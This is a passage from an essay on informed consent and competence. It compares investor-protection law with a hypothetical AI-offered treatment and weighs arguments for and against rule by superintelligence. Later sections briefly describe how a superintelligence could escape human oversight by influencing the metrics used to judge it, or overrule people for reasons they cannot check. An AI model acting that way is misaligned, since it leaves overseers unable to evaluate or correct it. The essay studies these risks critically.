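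The Supreme Court reversed them, with two justices dissenting. It held that the exemption covers offers to people who don't need the Act's protection because they are "able to fend for themselves". This depended mainly on whether they had access to the kind of information that registration would have disclosed, and the number of people who received the offer was not decisive. A senior executive might have that access because of her job, but nobody had shown that the stenographer did. The court also put the burden of proof on the company, so the SEC did not have to show that the employees were ignorant.

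In this sense, being able to fend for oneself has little to do with intelligence. A brilliant stenographer would still have needed protection if she couldn't see the company's financial figures.

Companies found the test hard to apply because they couldn't be sure in advance which buyers a court would decide knew enough to protect themselves. Uyeda (2024), in *Remarks At The 51st Annual Securities Regulation Institute*, recounts that this uncertainty led the SEC to adopt a formal rule in 1974, the forerunner of today's Rule 506. In 1982 the SEC added a much simpler test, based mostly on how much money the buyer has.

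### The accredited-investor rule

An individual is an accredited investor if she earned more than $200,000 in each of the past two years, or more than $300,000 together with her spouse, and reasonably expects to do so again this year. She also qualifies if her net worth, alone or with her spouse, is above $1 million, not counting the home she lives in. Since December 2020, the SEC's *Order Designating Certain Professional Licenses as Qualifying Natural Persons* (2020) has let people qualify, whatever their income or wealth, if they hold one of three licences for selling securities or advising investors.

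Once an investor qualifies, a company can sell unregistered shares to her without asking whether she understands them. The law still forbids the company to defraud her, but doesn't require it to give her the disclosures that other buyers would receive.

The SEC has never raised the income and wealth thresholds to keep up with inflation, although prices have more than tripled since 1982. As a result, the share of American households that qualify rose from about 1.8% in 1983 to 18.5% in 2022, according to *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025). Very little of this growth required households to learn more about investing. Dorsey's *SEC Review of Accredited Investor Definition* (2023) cites an SEC estimate that 31% could qualify by 2032.

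Under one version of Rule 506, a company may also sell to up to 35 non-accredited buyers if each can evaluate the merits and risks of the investment, alone or with the help of a purchaser representative. The representative usually can't be one of the company's directors, officers or major shareholders, and must disclose any significant ties to the company. The buyer must acknowledge the representative in writing.

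The law does require understanding here, but the buyer and her representative can meet the requirement together. It applies only to people of modest means, so a millionaire with no representative can buy the same shares without understanding them at all.

### Whether wealthy investors understand more

The SEC describes accredited investors as people whose "financial sophistication and ability to sustain the risk of loss" or "ability to fend for themselves" makes registration unnecessary. Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026) explains that the rule has mostly used wealth as a proxy for sophistication. Carman and colleagues, mainly SEC economists, collected some of the best evidence on whether this proxy works.

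The researchers used a nationally representative survey of 6,392 Americans. About 12.6% of individuals qualified as accredited investors, mostly through net worth. This is lower than the household figure, partly because the surveys counted income differently. They then compared accredited investors with people who had investments but did not qualify.

| Measure | Accredited investors | Other investors |
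|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of mutual funds (out of 11) | 5.93 | 3.73 |
| Financial literacy (out of 3) | 2.47 | 2.09 |
| Numeracy (out of 3) | 1.60 | 1.37 |
| Use a professional for investment decisions | 45.3% | 19.0% |
| Have been persuaded to invest by a promise of high or guaranteed returns | 16.6% | 10.1% |

Accredited investors did better on all three tests of knowledge, so wealth is some evidence of understanding, though poor evidence about any particular person. The fund scores varied so much within each group that, if they roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ordinary investor would beat a randomly chosen accredited one almost three times in ten.

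The tests were also fairly basic. One numeracy question was how many sixes to expect in 70 throws of a loaded die that shows a six twice as often as any other number. The answer is 20, because a six has two chances in seven. Accredited investors got barely half of the three numeracy questions right. Someone who struggles with that question will probably struggle to judge a start-up that has a small chance of an enormous return.

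The last row of the table does not support the idea that wealthy people are especially good at looking after themselves. It may not be evidence against the gate either, because some people may have been thinking of safe products that do guarantee a return, and wealthy people probably receive more sales pitches.

The survey can't show how much of the difference comes from wealth itself. Accredited investors are also older and better educated, and roughly one in 12 qualified only because they said they held a professional licence. This matters less to a regulator choosing whom to admit, since wealth can be a useful proxy without causing what it indicates. But it suggests that testing people's knowledge directly would sort them better than checking their wealth.

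### Qualifying by exam or with an adviser

On 30 September 2026 the SEC asked for comments on letting people qualify by passing an exam. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, would write the exam. Anyone 18 or over could take it, and it would have about 75 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as investment risks, financial statements and conflicts of interest. A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposal* (2026) reports that the exam would cost about $100 and that a pass would be valid for ten years. The SEC is also considering whether to let accountants, financial planners and some other professionals qualify.

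These routes would supplement the wealth tests, so a rich person could still invest without taking the exam. Comments are due by 4 December 2026, and until the SEC acts, the three licences from 2020 remain the only professional qualifications that count. According to Taft's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of “Accredited Investor”*, the House has also passed the INVEST Act, which would require the SEC to set up an examination process within a year of enactment.

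SEC Chairman Paul Atkins defends letting people qualify for private investments by exam. He asks why the law should shut out a finance professor who earns $100,000 while presuming that people who inherit money are better qualified. His question is reasonable, but it is unclear how much a multiple-choice exam can establish. NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, wants any exam to test whether investors understand that the seller of a private investment knows more than they do, and would prefer to combine the exam with practical experience. The new exam is modeled on an existing FINRA exam for people entering the industry, which NASAA had already told Congress it opposed using.

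The SEC says it knows of no evidence that the 2020 licences have harmed investors. This is only mildly reassuring, because most people with those licences presumably work in finance. Financial Planning's *SEC opens gates to accredited investor status* reports that two commissioners who opposed the 2020 change also complained that the SEC didn't know how many private offerings took place, which makes harm hard to notice.

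The Informed Investor Access Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would go further. According to Mondaq's *Broadening Access To Private Markets*, a person could qualify by receiving personalized advice from a registered adviser or broker, regardless of wealth and without passing an exam. The bill was still with a House committee that month.

Some advisers dislike the bill. In The Daily Upside's *Should Advised Clients Automatically Become Accredited Investors?*, the adviser Tara Unverzagt says that "Just having an advisor doesn't make you qualified" and that many advisers may know no more about private investments than their clients do. The rule on purchaser representatives requires that the buyer and the representative together be able to judge the investment, whereas the bill, as the article describes it, requires only that a registered professional give advice.

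### Understanding, bearing a loss and having advice

An exam measures understanding, a wealth test measures the ability to bear a loss, and the proposed bill would measure access to advice. A person can easily have one of these without the others. Atkins's professor may understand a start-up perfectly and be ruined when it fails, while the heir may easily absorb the same loss without having understood the investment at all. A client with an excellent adviser may neither understand the start-up nor be able to afford to lose the money.

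The SEC's definition mixes all this together, which makes it hard to say when the rule has failed. Peirce (2020), in *Statement On Amending The “Accredited Investor” Definition*, separates two of the elements, arguing that wealth may show that investors can withstand a loss but certainly doesn't show that they are sophisticated.

The ability to bear a loss can nevertheless replace understanding to a limited extent, because the error-balancing formula requires less certainty about a person's competence when a mistake would do less harm. Suppose a failed investment would cost a retired teacher her home, and this would be nine times as bad as wrongly stopping her from investing. She should have to show a 90% chance of being competent. If the same investment would cost the heir only some spare cash, and the two mistakes would be equally bad, a 50% chance is enough, even though he is no more competent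 than the teacher.

The actual rule is a crude version of this because it ignores how much of their wealth people put at risk. Someone with $1.1 million in retirement savings can put all of it into one company. Carman and colleagues estimate that excluding retirement accounts from net worth would reduce the share of people who qualify from 12.6% to 9.4%. So about a quarter of accredited investors qualify only because of money they are probably counting on for old age. In 2020, the Consumer Federation of America told the SEC that some people were risking savings they could "ill-afford" to lose.

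Peirce would prefer to have no restriction. She points out that a person who stays out of an investment also loses something, including the chance of a better return and the right to decide for herself. Maya's case required the same correction, since overriding her would take away a large chance of survival. The correction is less pressing in finance, where the excluded investor has decent alternatives. Alvin Carlos, another adviser quoted by The Daily Upside, thinks a cheap, diversified portfolio of public investments is more than enough to build wealth.

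### What the seller owes

A rule that limits who may invest does not stop a seller from recommending a bad investment to someone who qualifies. Suitability duties address this by regulating the recommendation.

FINRA's suitability rule, Rule 2111, has three parts. Reasonable-basis suitability requires a broker to research an investment and have good grounds for thinking it suits at least some investors. Both the firm and the individual broker must understand its risks and rewards. If they don't, recommending it breaks the rule even if the client makes money. Customer-specific suitability requires the investment to suit this client, given her age, finances, experience, goals and tolerance for risk. Quantitative suitability forbids a series of trades that is excessive as a whole, even if each trade looks sensible. It targets brokers who trade constantly to earn commissions.

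In June 2020 Regulation Best Interest replaced this rule for recommendations to ordinary retail customers. It keeps the three requirements and adds that a broker must not put its own interests ahead of the customer's. The broker must consider costs and reasonably available alternatives, disclose its conflicts of interest and, in some cases, reduce or eliminate them. Disclosure alone doesn't satisfy the regulation, and a customer can't waive the duty. Informed consent is usually understood very differently, as allowing a competent adult who has heard the risks to permit nearly anything that affects only her.

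However, both American rules cover only recommendations. A customer who asks for a dreadful investment on her own initiative can generally have it.

The European Union makes this distinction more explicitly in MiFID II, its main law on investment services. A firm that advises a client or manages her portfolio must carry out a suitability test, which covers her knowledge and experience, her financial situation and ability to bear losses, and her goals and tolerance for risk. The firm may recommend an investment only if it fits her goals, she could afford the losses, and she has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, so wealth can't substitute for understanding.

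A firm that sells a complex product without giving advice has to apply only the less demanding appropriateness test. The firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience and warn her if the product seems wrong for her, but the law then lets her go ahead. For simple products that she orders on her own initiative, the firm can usually skip this test.

The difference has a reasonable basis, because a client who places her own order is relying on her own judgment rather than an adviser's. But a seller can influence what she orders without recommending anything, for example by choosing which products she sees first, and the weaker test does little about that.

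### Deutsche Bank's spread ladder swap

In March 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided how well a client must understand a product that the bank understands much better. The client, Ille, was a medium-sized supplier of washroom products. In 2005, on Deutsche Bank's advice, it had agreed to a five-year spread ladder swap, a contract in which the two sides exchanged interest payments on an imaginary loan of €2 million.

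The bank paid Ille a fixed 3% a year. Ille paid 1.5% in the first year, and after that a rate that depended on the gap, or spread, between long-term and short-term interest rates. The formula for each half-year was roughly:

new rate = previous rate + 3 × (set level − spread)

Suppose the set level is 0.85 percentage points and the spread falls to 0.25. The rate then rises by 1.8 points, and because each new rate builds on the last, it rises by another 1.8 points every half-year that the spread stays there. It goes from 1.5% to 3.3%, then 5.1%, then 6.9%, when Ille would pay €69,000 for the half-year and receive €30,000.

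Ille's rate could not fall below zero but had no upper limit, so the bank could lose at most about €270,000 over the five years, while Ille's possible losses were unlimited. The spread did narrow, and in January 2007 Ille paid €566,850 to end the contract.

Two lower courts rejected Ille's claim. One of the company's representatives was a trained economist, which seemed to suggest that the company could protect its own interests. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed, holding that an economics degree does not show that someone knows the specific risks of a spread ladder swap, much less that her employer is willing to take them. This reasoning counts against the idea that a general exam could certify people for ten years to judge particular investments.

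The court held that, for such a complex product, the bank had to make sure its client knew essentially as much about the risk as the bank did. Only then could the client take responsibility for deciding whether to accept the bet. The bank had to go beyond reciting the formula and explain its results under every conceivable movement of the spread. It also had to make clear that unlimited losses were a real and possibly ruinous danger, not just a theoretical one.

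Ille won about €541,000 in damages on a narrower point. Deutsche Bank had set the terms so that the contract had a negative value of about €80,000 for Ille at signing. The bank could sell its corresponding advantage on the market, and it had not told Ille about the negative value. The court regarded this as a serious conflict of interest, because the bank profited from terms that were bad for the company it was advising.

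The demand for equal knowledge concerns the risk of one transaction, not everything the bank knows about finance. If it covered everything, it would defeat much of the point of having an adviser, since people hire one because she knows more than they do. The demand makes most sense when the adviser is on the other side of the bet. A client who can't rely on her adviser's loyalty has to be able to check the advice, and for that she needs to know what the adviser knows.

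The standard was strict, but a bank could meet it for the spread ladder swap. Anyone can work through the formula with a calculator, and a patient banker could have shown Ille what would happen if the spread narrowed. The gap in understanding was wide only because nobody had tried hard enough to explain the swap.

### Why Maya can't qualify by bearing the loss

A similar rule for cases like Maya's would need a criterion equivalent to wealth. One suggestion is that the dying should qualify, because they have the least to lose. Maya will probably die soon anyway, so if a treatment did nothing worse than kill her, she would lose much less than a healthy woman would.

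This would work if death were the worst possible result, but for Maya it may not be. She might survive in a terrible state, and her illness would not make that easier to bear. The heir can lose a million dollars and still be the same man with the rest of his fortune, but Maya has no other mind to rely on if the treatment harms hers. A court could give Ille back most of its money, but damages would not reverse Maya's treatment.

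An exam would not help either. Maya could learn everything humans know about AI and medicine and still not know what the treatment would do to her thinking, just as the brilliant stenographer could not judge the stock without seeing the figures. By the standard in *Ralston Purina*, nobody can fend for themselves against an offer whose effects no human can learn. The court's remedy was registration, but a registration document for the treatment would omit those same effects.

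A purchaser representative for Maya would face the same difficulty, because she and the representative together would still have to be able to evaluate the risk.

### A suitability duty for an AI

The seller's duty has a better chance because it doesn't require Maya to understand everything. Reasonable-basis suitability requires the party making the recommendation to understand the treatment, and the AI may understand it better than any bank understands its products. Customer-specific suitability would require the AI to find out what Maya cares about and to recommend the treatment only if its effects, including those the AI can't describe, would serve what she cares about. Quantitative suitability would forbid a series of alterations that each seemed acceptable but together left her with a mind she would never have chosen.

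If the hospital counted as the seller, it would break the reasonable-basis rule by recommending the treatment on the AI's instructions, because nobody on its staff understands the risks. It could avoid this only if the law treated the AI's understanding as the hospital's own, much as the law lets an investor rely on her representative's. The rule would then no longer ensure that any human knew what Maya was buying.

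The European rules would fit Maya's case badly. Under MiFID II's suitability test, the AI could not recommend the treatment because she can't understand the risks. But if it only listed the treatment and waited for her to ask, the appropriateness test would let it warn her and proceed. Whether she got the treatment would depend on who raised the subject, even though its effects on her mind would be the same. The German court's demand for equal knowledge would also rule out a recommendation, because no explanation could give Maya essentially the same knowledge of the risk as the AI.

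The narrower ground on which Ille won is more useful. Maya can understand who profits from the treatment even if she can't understand what it does. The law could require the AI, or the company that runs it, to disclose whether it gains money, data or influence when she accepts. Disclosing no gain wouldn't show that the treatment was good for her, but a conflict of interest would be a strong reason to distrust the recommendation.

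All of this depends on someone being able to enforce the duty. The SEC said that Regulation Best Interest gave customers no new right to sue, so regulators do much of the enforcement, although customers can bring claims in arbitration. The German judges could hold Deutsche Bank to account because people outside the bank could read the formula and calculate what the contract was worth when it was signed. No outsider could calculate what Maya's treatment was worth to her, and if it went wrong in a way humans couldn't describe, a court might not be able to tell.

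The Supreme Court put the burden of proof on Ralston Purina. Putting it on the AI would help only if a human judge could follow the proof. Otherwise the judge would have to block every such treatment or accept the AI's word.

A regulator could still enforce parts of the duty. It could check whether the AI asked Maya what she valued and whether the AI's owner profited from her answer. It could check whether earlier patients survived as often as the AI had predicted, and whether families thought those patients were better or worse off. These checks could catch a careless seller and sometimes a greedy one, but they would be much less likely to catch an AI that asked all the right questions and then recommended a treatment whose worst effects no patient or relative could recognize.

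## Whether a much greater intelligence makes everyone incompetent

So far, Maya's competence has been in doubt only because nobody can describe the effects of one treatment. The bioethicist Daniel Wikler argued that people of ordinary ability could lose the right to make any of their own decisions because others had become much more able. If enhanced humans could have that effect, a superintelligence might make every human incompetent.

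### Wikler's argument

Wikler first took up the problem in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the then-standard term for people with mild intellectual disabilities. Societies restricted what these people could sign or agree to, for their own protection, apparently on the grounds that everyone else was more intelligent. But gifted people are more intelligent than average people, and hardly anyone thinks this entitles them to take over average people's affairs.

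Wikler returned to the problem in a 2009 chapter on enhancing human intelligence, which Hanson (2009) quotes at length in *Future Incompetence*. Wikler observes that people with mild or even moderate disabilities often don't seem dull to themselves on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. The majority has arranged the city to suit itself, so the newcomers become incompetent there. They then need supervision, and society takes away some of their rights to protect them.

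Suppose Ben, who has a mild intellectual disability, works on his uncle's farm. His uncle pays him in cash, and he spends it at a shop where everyone knows him. When he moves to the city, his mental abilities stay the same, but the demands on them increase. He needs a bank account and a tenancy agreement, and he has to recognize fraudulent emails. He loses his savings to a fraud, and a court appoints someone to manage his money.

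Wikler then imagines that some people greatly enhance their intelligence and the rest of us don't. He asks whether the enhanced would be within their rights to deprive us of ours, presumably with humanitarian intentions, and answers, "In a word: yes." His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is incompetent to make a decision if her abilities fall well short of what her surroundings demand.
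2. Society may take decisions away from incompetent people to protect them from serious or irreversible harm.
3. More able people may arrange those surroundings to suit themselves, even if this makes less able people incompetent.
4. People with greatly enhanced minds could arrange surroundings that ordinary people could not cope with.
5. So enhanced people could justifiably take decisions away from ordinary people.

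In support of premise 3, Wikler points out that even humane societies don't recognize a right to self-determination that rules out every arrangement disadvantaging less talented people. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas, 2015) describes a similar possibility in politics. Most people think that ordinary adults may set up democratic institutions that children and some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. Beings far more capable than us might likewise have a right to set up institutions too sophisticated for us. This would shut us out of politics, but Wikler's conclusion concerns decisions about our own lives, and someone who can't follow the work of a parliament may still be able to decide about her own surgery.

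### Replacing the enhanced majority with a superintelligence

Premise 4 becomes easier to believe if the argument concerns a superintelligence instead of the enhanced majority. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) reports that AI systems can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like a judge's, and he expects future systems to produce and enforce law. Those systems would then arrange an important part of everyone's surroundings. Kolt recognizes that this is speculative. He treats superintelligence as a possibility worth preparing for and insists that people can still shape what happens to the law.

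Premise 3 becomes harder to believe. The majority has some claim to a complicated city because it lives there and benefits from the banks and the trains. It is unclear whether an AI would have a comparable claim to surroundings that suit it. The majority can also say that simplifying the city for Ben would be expensive. A superintelligence could presumably provide a simple version of almost anything at little cost, so it would have less excuse for leaving people unable to cope. However, people might choose the complicated surroundings themselves for their benefits.

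The AI has given Maya another option but hasn't rearranged her surroundings. She has the same disease and the same family. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Devil's Offers* (2008) that giving people more options can harm them, even if they are free to decline. A powerful enough technology could tempt them with choices that they are badly equipped to resist or judge. The offer could therefore create a demand that Maya can't meet. The AI could remove that demand by withdrawing the offer, but she would lose her 90% chance of survival.

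### Three accounts of competence

Wikler's conclusion depends on what makes someone competent. On a comparative account, a person is incompetent if someone else could make the decision much better. On a fixed-threshold account, she is competent if she has a certain level of ability, which stays the same whatever other people can do and wherever she lives. On a surroundings account, the level she needs depends on how difficult her actual surroundings make the decision.

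The accounts give different results for Ben and Maya. The table assumes that a superintelligence exists and that Maya's ability is above any reasonable fixed threshold.

| Account | Ben's money, when he moves to the city | Maya's flu vaccination | Maya's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Incompetent, as he already was on the farm | Incompetent | Incompetent |
| Fixed threshold | No change | Competent | Competent |
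| Surroundings | Becomes incompetent | Competent | Incompetent, if she has to grasp the effects |

Under the comparative account, everyone would become incompetent to make nearly every decision as soon as a superintelligence existed, even if it never spoke to anyone. Maya would lose her competence to choose her own lunch, although she would choose it as well as she did before. Most patients would already be incompetent to refuse an operation, because their surgeons know more about it. These are good reasons to reject the account.

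On the fixed-threshold account, a superintelligence makes nobody incompetent. But the threshold has to be set somewhere, and den Hartogh points out that although how much someone understands is a fact, how much is enough for others to respect her decision is a moral choice. If the law required perfect understanding, hardly anyone would be competent to decide anything. A fixed threshold also works badly for Ben. A threshold low enough to let him control his money on the farm would not protect him from fraudsters in the city, while one high enough to protect him in the city would needlessly take away that control on the farm.

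The surroundings account explains Ben's case best, and it fits the usual view that competence is specific to a decision. Wikler's first premise uses the same account, but the account supports a narrower conclusion than his. A superintelligence would make everyone incompetent only for decisions that demanded more than any human could manage. Maya could still decide about her lunch, her flu vaccination and most other things, unless the AI or the people using it made those decisions much harder too.

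Nobody knows how many decisions would become too hard for everyone. In *The Ethical Event Horizon*, Fly (2025) claims that there are measurable boundaries beyond which a less intelligent being can't comprehend the ethical implications of an act. His evidence includes research suggesting that people can hold only about four chunks of information in mind at once. He imagines a superintelligence looking at a runaway trolley and seeing decades of maintenance schedules and budget decisions behind it. His argument is highly speculative and relies heavily on analogy. People get round the limits of their memory by writing things down, and someone deciding whether to divert a trolley doesn't usually need to know the history of its maintenance budget. Such boundaries may exist, as may Conitzer's options that no human could think of, but nobody has shown where the boundaries are.

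### Hanson's challenge to paternalists

The economist Robin Hanson uses Wikler's chapter to test paternalists, who would override other people's choices for those people's own good. He asks whether paternalists, if they think their superior minds justify ruling other people's lives, would accept rule by future people with greatly enhanced minds.

A paternalist who holds the comparative account has to accept that a much greater intelligence would make everyone incompetent, including her. One who believes in a fixed threshold can consistently deny this, though she should explain why the threshold falls just below people like her. If she holds the surroundings account, she should accept some restrictions on herself, under the same terms she would impose on Ben. Others could overrule her only on decisions she couldn't manage even with help, and only to prevent serious harm.

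Many people would feel humiliated even by these limited restrictions. Wikler asks whether "the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet". That may partly explain the discomfort, but the discomfort could also show that we underestimate what Ben loses when someone else manages his money. Hanson's challenge is therefore at least as good a reason to restrict Ben less as to accept restrictions on ourselves.

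### The classical-liberal reply

Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, replies that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent people for their own good, but doesn't let enhanced people restrict people of ordinary ability. So enhanced people could not cite how we treat Ben as a precedent for restricting us.

One can defend this position with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which forbids interfering with a person merely for his own good. According to *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation*, Mill meant this to protect only people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children and others who aren't yet capable of listening to reason. There is a good argument for drawing the line there. Warning someone who can't respond to reasons does no good, so controlling him may be the only way to protect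 him. But anyone who knows better can warn a person who can respond to reasons. A more intelligent being should be better at giving advice, so it should need to control people less.

Ben is a problem for this reply because he can listen to reason too. If he meets the threshold for competence, liberals should give him back control of his money and offer him advice, even though he may lose the money again. If he falls below it because city life is too complicated for him, they need to explain why an even more complicated world couldn't put the rest of us below it.

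The argument also works best when the adviser can explain its reasons. An AI that knew Maya was about to take the wrong dose of a drug could explain why the dose was wrong and wouldn't need to control her. If it thought she should accept the indescribable effects of its treatment, it could tell her so but couldn't fully explain why.

### Equal status above a threshold

A different defence appeals to moral status, roughly how much a being matters morally for its own sake. Allen Buchanan, who had defended the sliding scale of competence with Dan Brock, argues in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that personhood is a threshold. Every being with the characteristics that make someone a person has the same status, even if others have far greater abilities, just as an 80-year-old citizen has no more votes than an 18-year-old.

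The philosopher Nicholas Agar disagrees with Buchanan. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, he argues that beings who lack the abilities required for a higher moral status cannot adequately describe those abilities, so our failure to describe a status above personhood is weak evidence against one. Agar thinks such statuses probably exist because moral concern already rises from rocks to animals to persons and could keep rising. Two steps are a fairly weak basis for predicting a third, but he is right that we would be poor judges of what lay above us. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also thinks Buchanan's defence fails.

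Jeff McMahan gives a reason to distrust convenient thresholds. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (McMahan, 2009) discusses people who think abortion is often permissible but killing a severely cognitively disabled adult is wrong. They might hope for a threshold of mental capacity that separates most such adults from conscious fetuses. McMahan calls it "highly serendipitous" for a threshold to fall just there, and premature infants would be below it while some animals would be above it. He is writing about the ethics of killing, not rule by superior minds, but a threshold that ordinary humans pass, and above which extra ability never matters, would also be convenient for us.

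Even if Buchanan is right, equal moral status doesn't answer Wikler's argument. A delirious patient has the same moral status as her doctor, and the doctor may still treat her without her consent. Equal status would forbid a superintelligence from using us the way we use farm animals and require anyone deciding for us to take our interests fully seriously, but it wouldn't settle who should decide.

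Den Hartogh argues that people can treat one another as moral equals only if they presume that everyone is competent until there is a reason for doubt. Unless competence depends on how a person's abilities compare with those of others, an AI's superior intelligence isn't such a reason, so the AI would have to prove that a particular decision demanded more than the person could manage.

### Living by one's own values

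In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two types of argument against paternalism in Mill. One is the utilitarian argument that people usually know their own interests best, so interfering with them tends to do more harm than good. This supports only a presumption against interference, because there may be exceptions. A superintelligence that reliably understood people's interests better than they did would be a very large exception.

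The other type of argument values free choice for its own sake. Mill wrote that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best simply "because it is his own mode". On this view, the AI's intelligence gives it no right to run Maya's life. Suppose she teaches the violin, and the AI correctly predicts that she would be happier as a marine biologist. It may tell her so, but she has the right to keep teaching, because it is her life and music matters more to her than being happier.

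This is the most convincing of the three replies, because it requires Maya to have some ability but not to know more than the AI about anything. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Autonomy and Enhancement*, observe that many mainstream accounts of autonomy include the ability to reason, so better reasoning could make a person more autonomous. A superintelligence might then be much more autonomous than any human. But that would give it a stronger claim to run its own life, if it has one, rather than a claim to run Maya's.

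The harder problem is that Maya has to connect her options with her values. She can do this when she chooses between the violin and marine biology, but not fully when she considers the treatment, because she doesn't know whether she would still care about music or her children afterwards. Her values give her a strong claim to make the decision but little help in deciding what to choose.

Dworkin also notes that even the argument from free choice allows some paternalism. Mill would not let a person sell himself into slavery, because the person would be using his freedom to give it up permanently. There would be a similar reason to stop Maya from accepting her treatment if it would leave her unable to choose for herself, but not if it would only change her tastes, and no human can find out which it would do.

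### From incompetence to rule by the more capable

Even if none of these replies works and Maya is incompetent to decide about the treatment, it doesn't follow that the AI may decide for her. For that, Wikler's argument would also need the premise that when someone is incompetent to make a decision, the most capable party available may make it.

Being more intelligent than an incompetent person doesn't give someone the authority to decide for them. A delirious patient doesn't come under the authority of the most intelligent person in the hospital. The parents of a mathematical prodigy may make decisions for her even if she is cleverer than they are, but a brilliant neighbour may not. Wikler asks whether we should be suspicious of people who appoint themselves guardians. John Moskop's *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* treats the question of who should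 act for an incompetent person as separate from whether anyone should, and argues for sharing the role among parents, professionals and legal advocates. Moskop also supports laws that limit guardianship to the decisions a person can't make. Under such a law, if Maya had a guardian for the treatment decision, she would keep control of everything else.

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that superior knowledge gives someone a right to rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies it to superintelligence and illustrates it with *State v. Loomis* (2016). In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime, but required warnings about its limitations and didn't allow it to determine the sentence. Rost doubts that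 this division of roles would hold if the gap in ability were much larger, because a judge can treat the program as an adviser only while she can form her own view.

An incompetent person may be better off left alone. Suppose Ben spends his week's wages on a guitar he can't play. Taking the guitar back might upset him more than losing the money, and premise 2 permits interference only to prevent serious or irreversible harm. Leaving people alone also makes sense when nobody else could decide any better. But if Maya is left alone, she goes without the treatment, which is a serious loss to accept in order to avoid rule by the AI.

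The other alternative is a loyal guardian whom others can remove. Rost discusses fiduciary theory, which bases authority on a duty to serve someone else. A person needn't have chosen her fiduciary, but the fiduciary must act in her interest, and it must be possible to end the arrangement. An AI that knew exactly what was good for Maya might still lack loyalty or be impossible to remove, so intelligence alone wouldn't qualify it as her guardian.

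### Whether the AI could earn the authority

The best case for letting a superintelligence decide comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. He argued that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They needn't understand its reasoning, but they must be able to assess its record. For example, a patient who wants to live might accept an AI's authority over her insulin doses if its patients had far fewer emergencies than other patients.

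Rost thinks this is the most promising route but says it gets harder as the gap in ability grows. A superintelligence could change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate how people would measure its performance and influence the results. People might need its help even to know whether they were measuring the right things.

A superintelligence might also be unable to explain its decisions to the people it overrules. Den Hartogh discusses Mill's example of a man about to step onto a bridge that is about to collapse. Someone who pulls him back can explain the danger, and he will probably be grateful. Den Hartogh also discusses a woman with dementia, whose carers may be able to justify controlling her money, but not to her. If a superintelligence overruled us for reasons that no human could understand, we would all be in her position.

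Rost makes a similar point about government. The reasoning of COMPAS was hidden only because its developer claimed a trade secret. Stronger disclosure laws might solve that problem, but they wouldn't help if the reasoning were too complex for people to understand.

The philosopher Philip Pettit considers a person dominated, and therefore unfree, if someone else can interfere with her arbitrarily, even if they never do. By this definition, even a benevolent superintelligence could leave people unfree. If it let them make every decision but could overrule them whenever it liked, they would be deciding only with its permission.

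People already give considerable power to experts they can't fully follow, such as central bankers. Rost explains that several checks make this tolerable. The bankers publish minutes, and if those are obscure, legislators can still question the bankers or replace them. With a superintelligence, these checks could fail together, because each requires people who can judge its performance for themselves.

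Rost's analysis is useful but speculative. It concerns a hypothetical system with a limited public role, and Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. Rost also considers only one system, while acknowledging that several with different goals might check one another. Rost defines a gap in ability as "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so the conclusion that those safeguards fail under a radical gap is partly true by definition. It also doesn't establish whether any real AI will be that far ahead of its overseers.

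The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of guardians could have enough knowledge and virtue to deserve power over everyone else. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, but the AI in Maya's case couldn't show any human that it was loyal. A human guardian could be loyal to her but would lack the knowledge.

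## How much understanding valid consent needs

If nobody else has a good claim to decide about Maya's treatment, it matters a great deal whether she can permit it herself. To give valid consent, she must be competent and also understand what she is agreeing to. Philosophers disagree about how much she must understand, and they have mainly debated this with medical research in mind, because volunteers often misunderstand the trials they join.

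### Consent as autonomous authorization

On the standard view, informed consent is an autonomous authorization. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp 1986) states this view most fully. A patient gives informed consent to an operation only if she authorizes it intentionally, understands it and is free from other people's control. Her understanding must be substantial but need not be complete. She doesn't need to know which thread the surgeon will use for the stitches, but she has to grasp the facts that matter to her decision. She can learn them anywhere, so a heart surgeon who needs heart surgery may understand enough before anyone explains it to her.

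Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this from a second sense of informed consent, which is consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. A patient who signs the required form after the required conversation may have consented in the second sense without understanding much.

On the standard view, a volunteer's consent to research is valid only if the volunteer understands everything the researcher has to disclose. The philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich find this view in all the major codes of research ethics (*Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, 2021). One set of international guidelines lists 26 things that researchers must tell volunteers, plus nine more for particular circumstances, and requires researchers to ensure that volunteers have adequately understood them.

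### What research volunteers understand

Many volunteers would fail this test. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 103 studies that asked participants, or sometimes their parents, about the trials they had joined. The table shows four of the topics covered. Randomization means assigning each person's treatment by chance, and a placebo is a dummy treatment.

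| What participants had to understand | Share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

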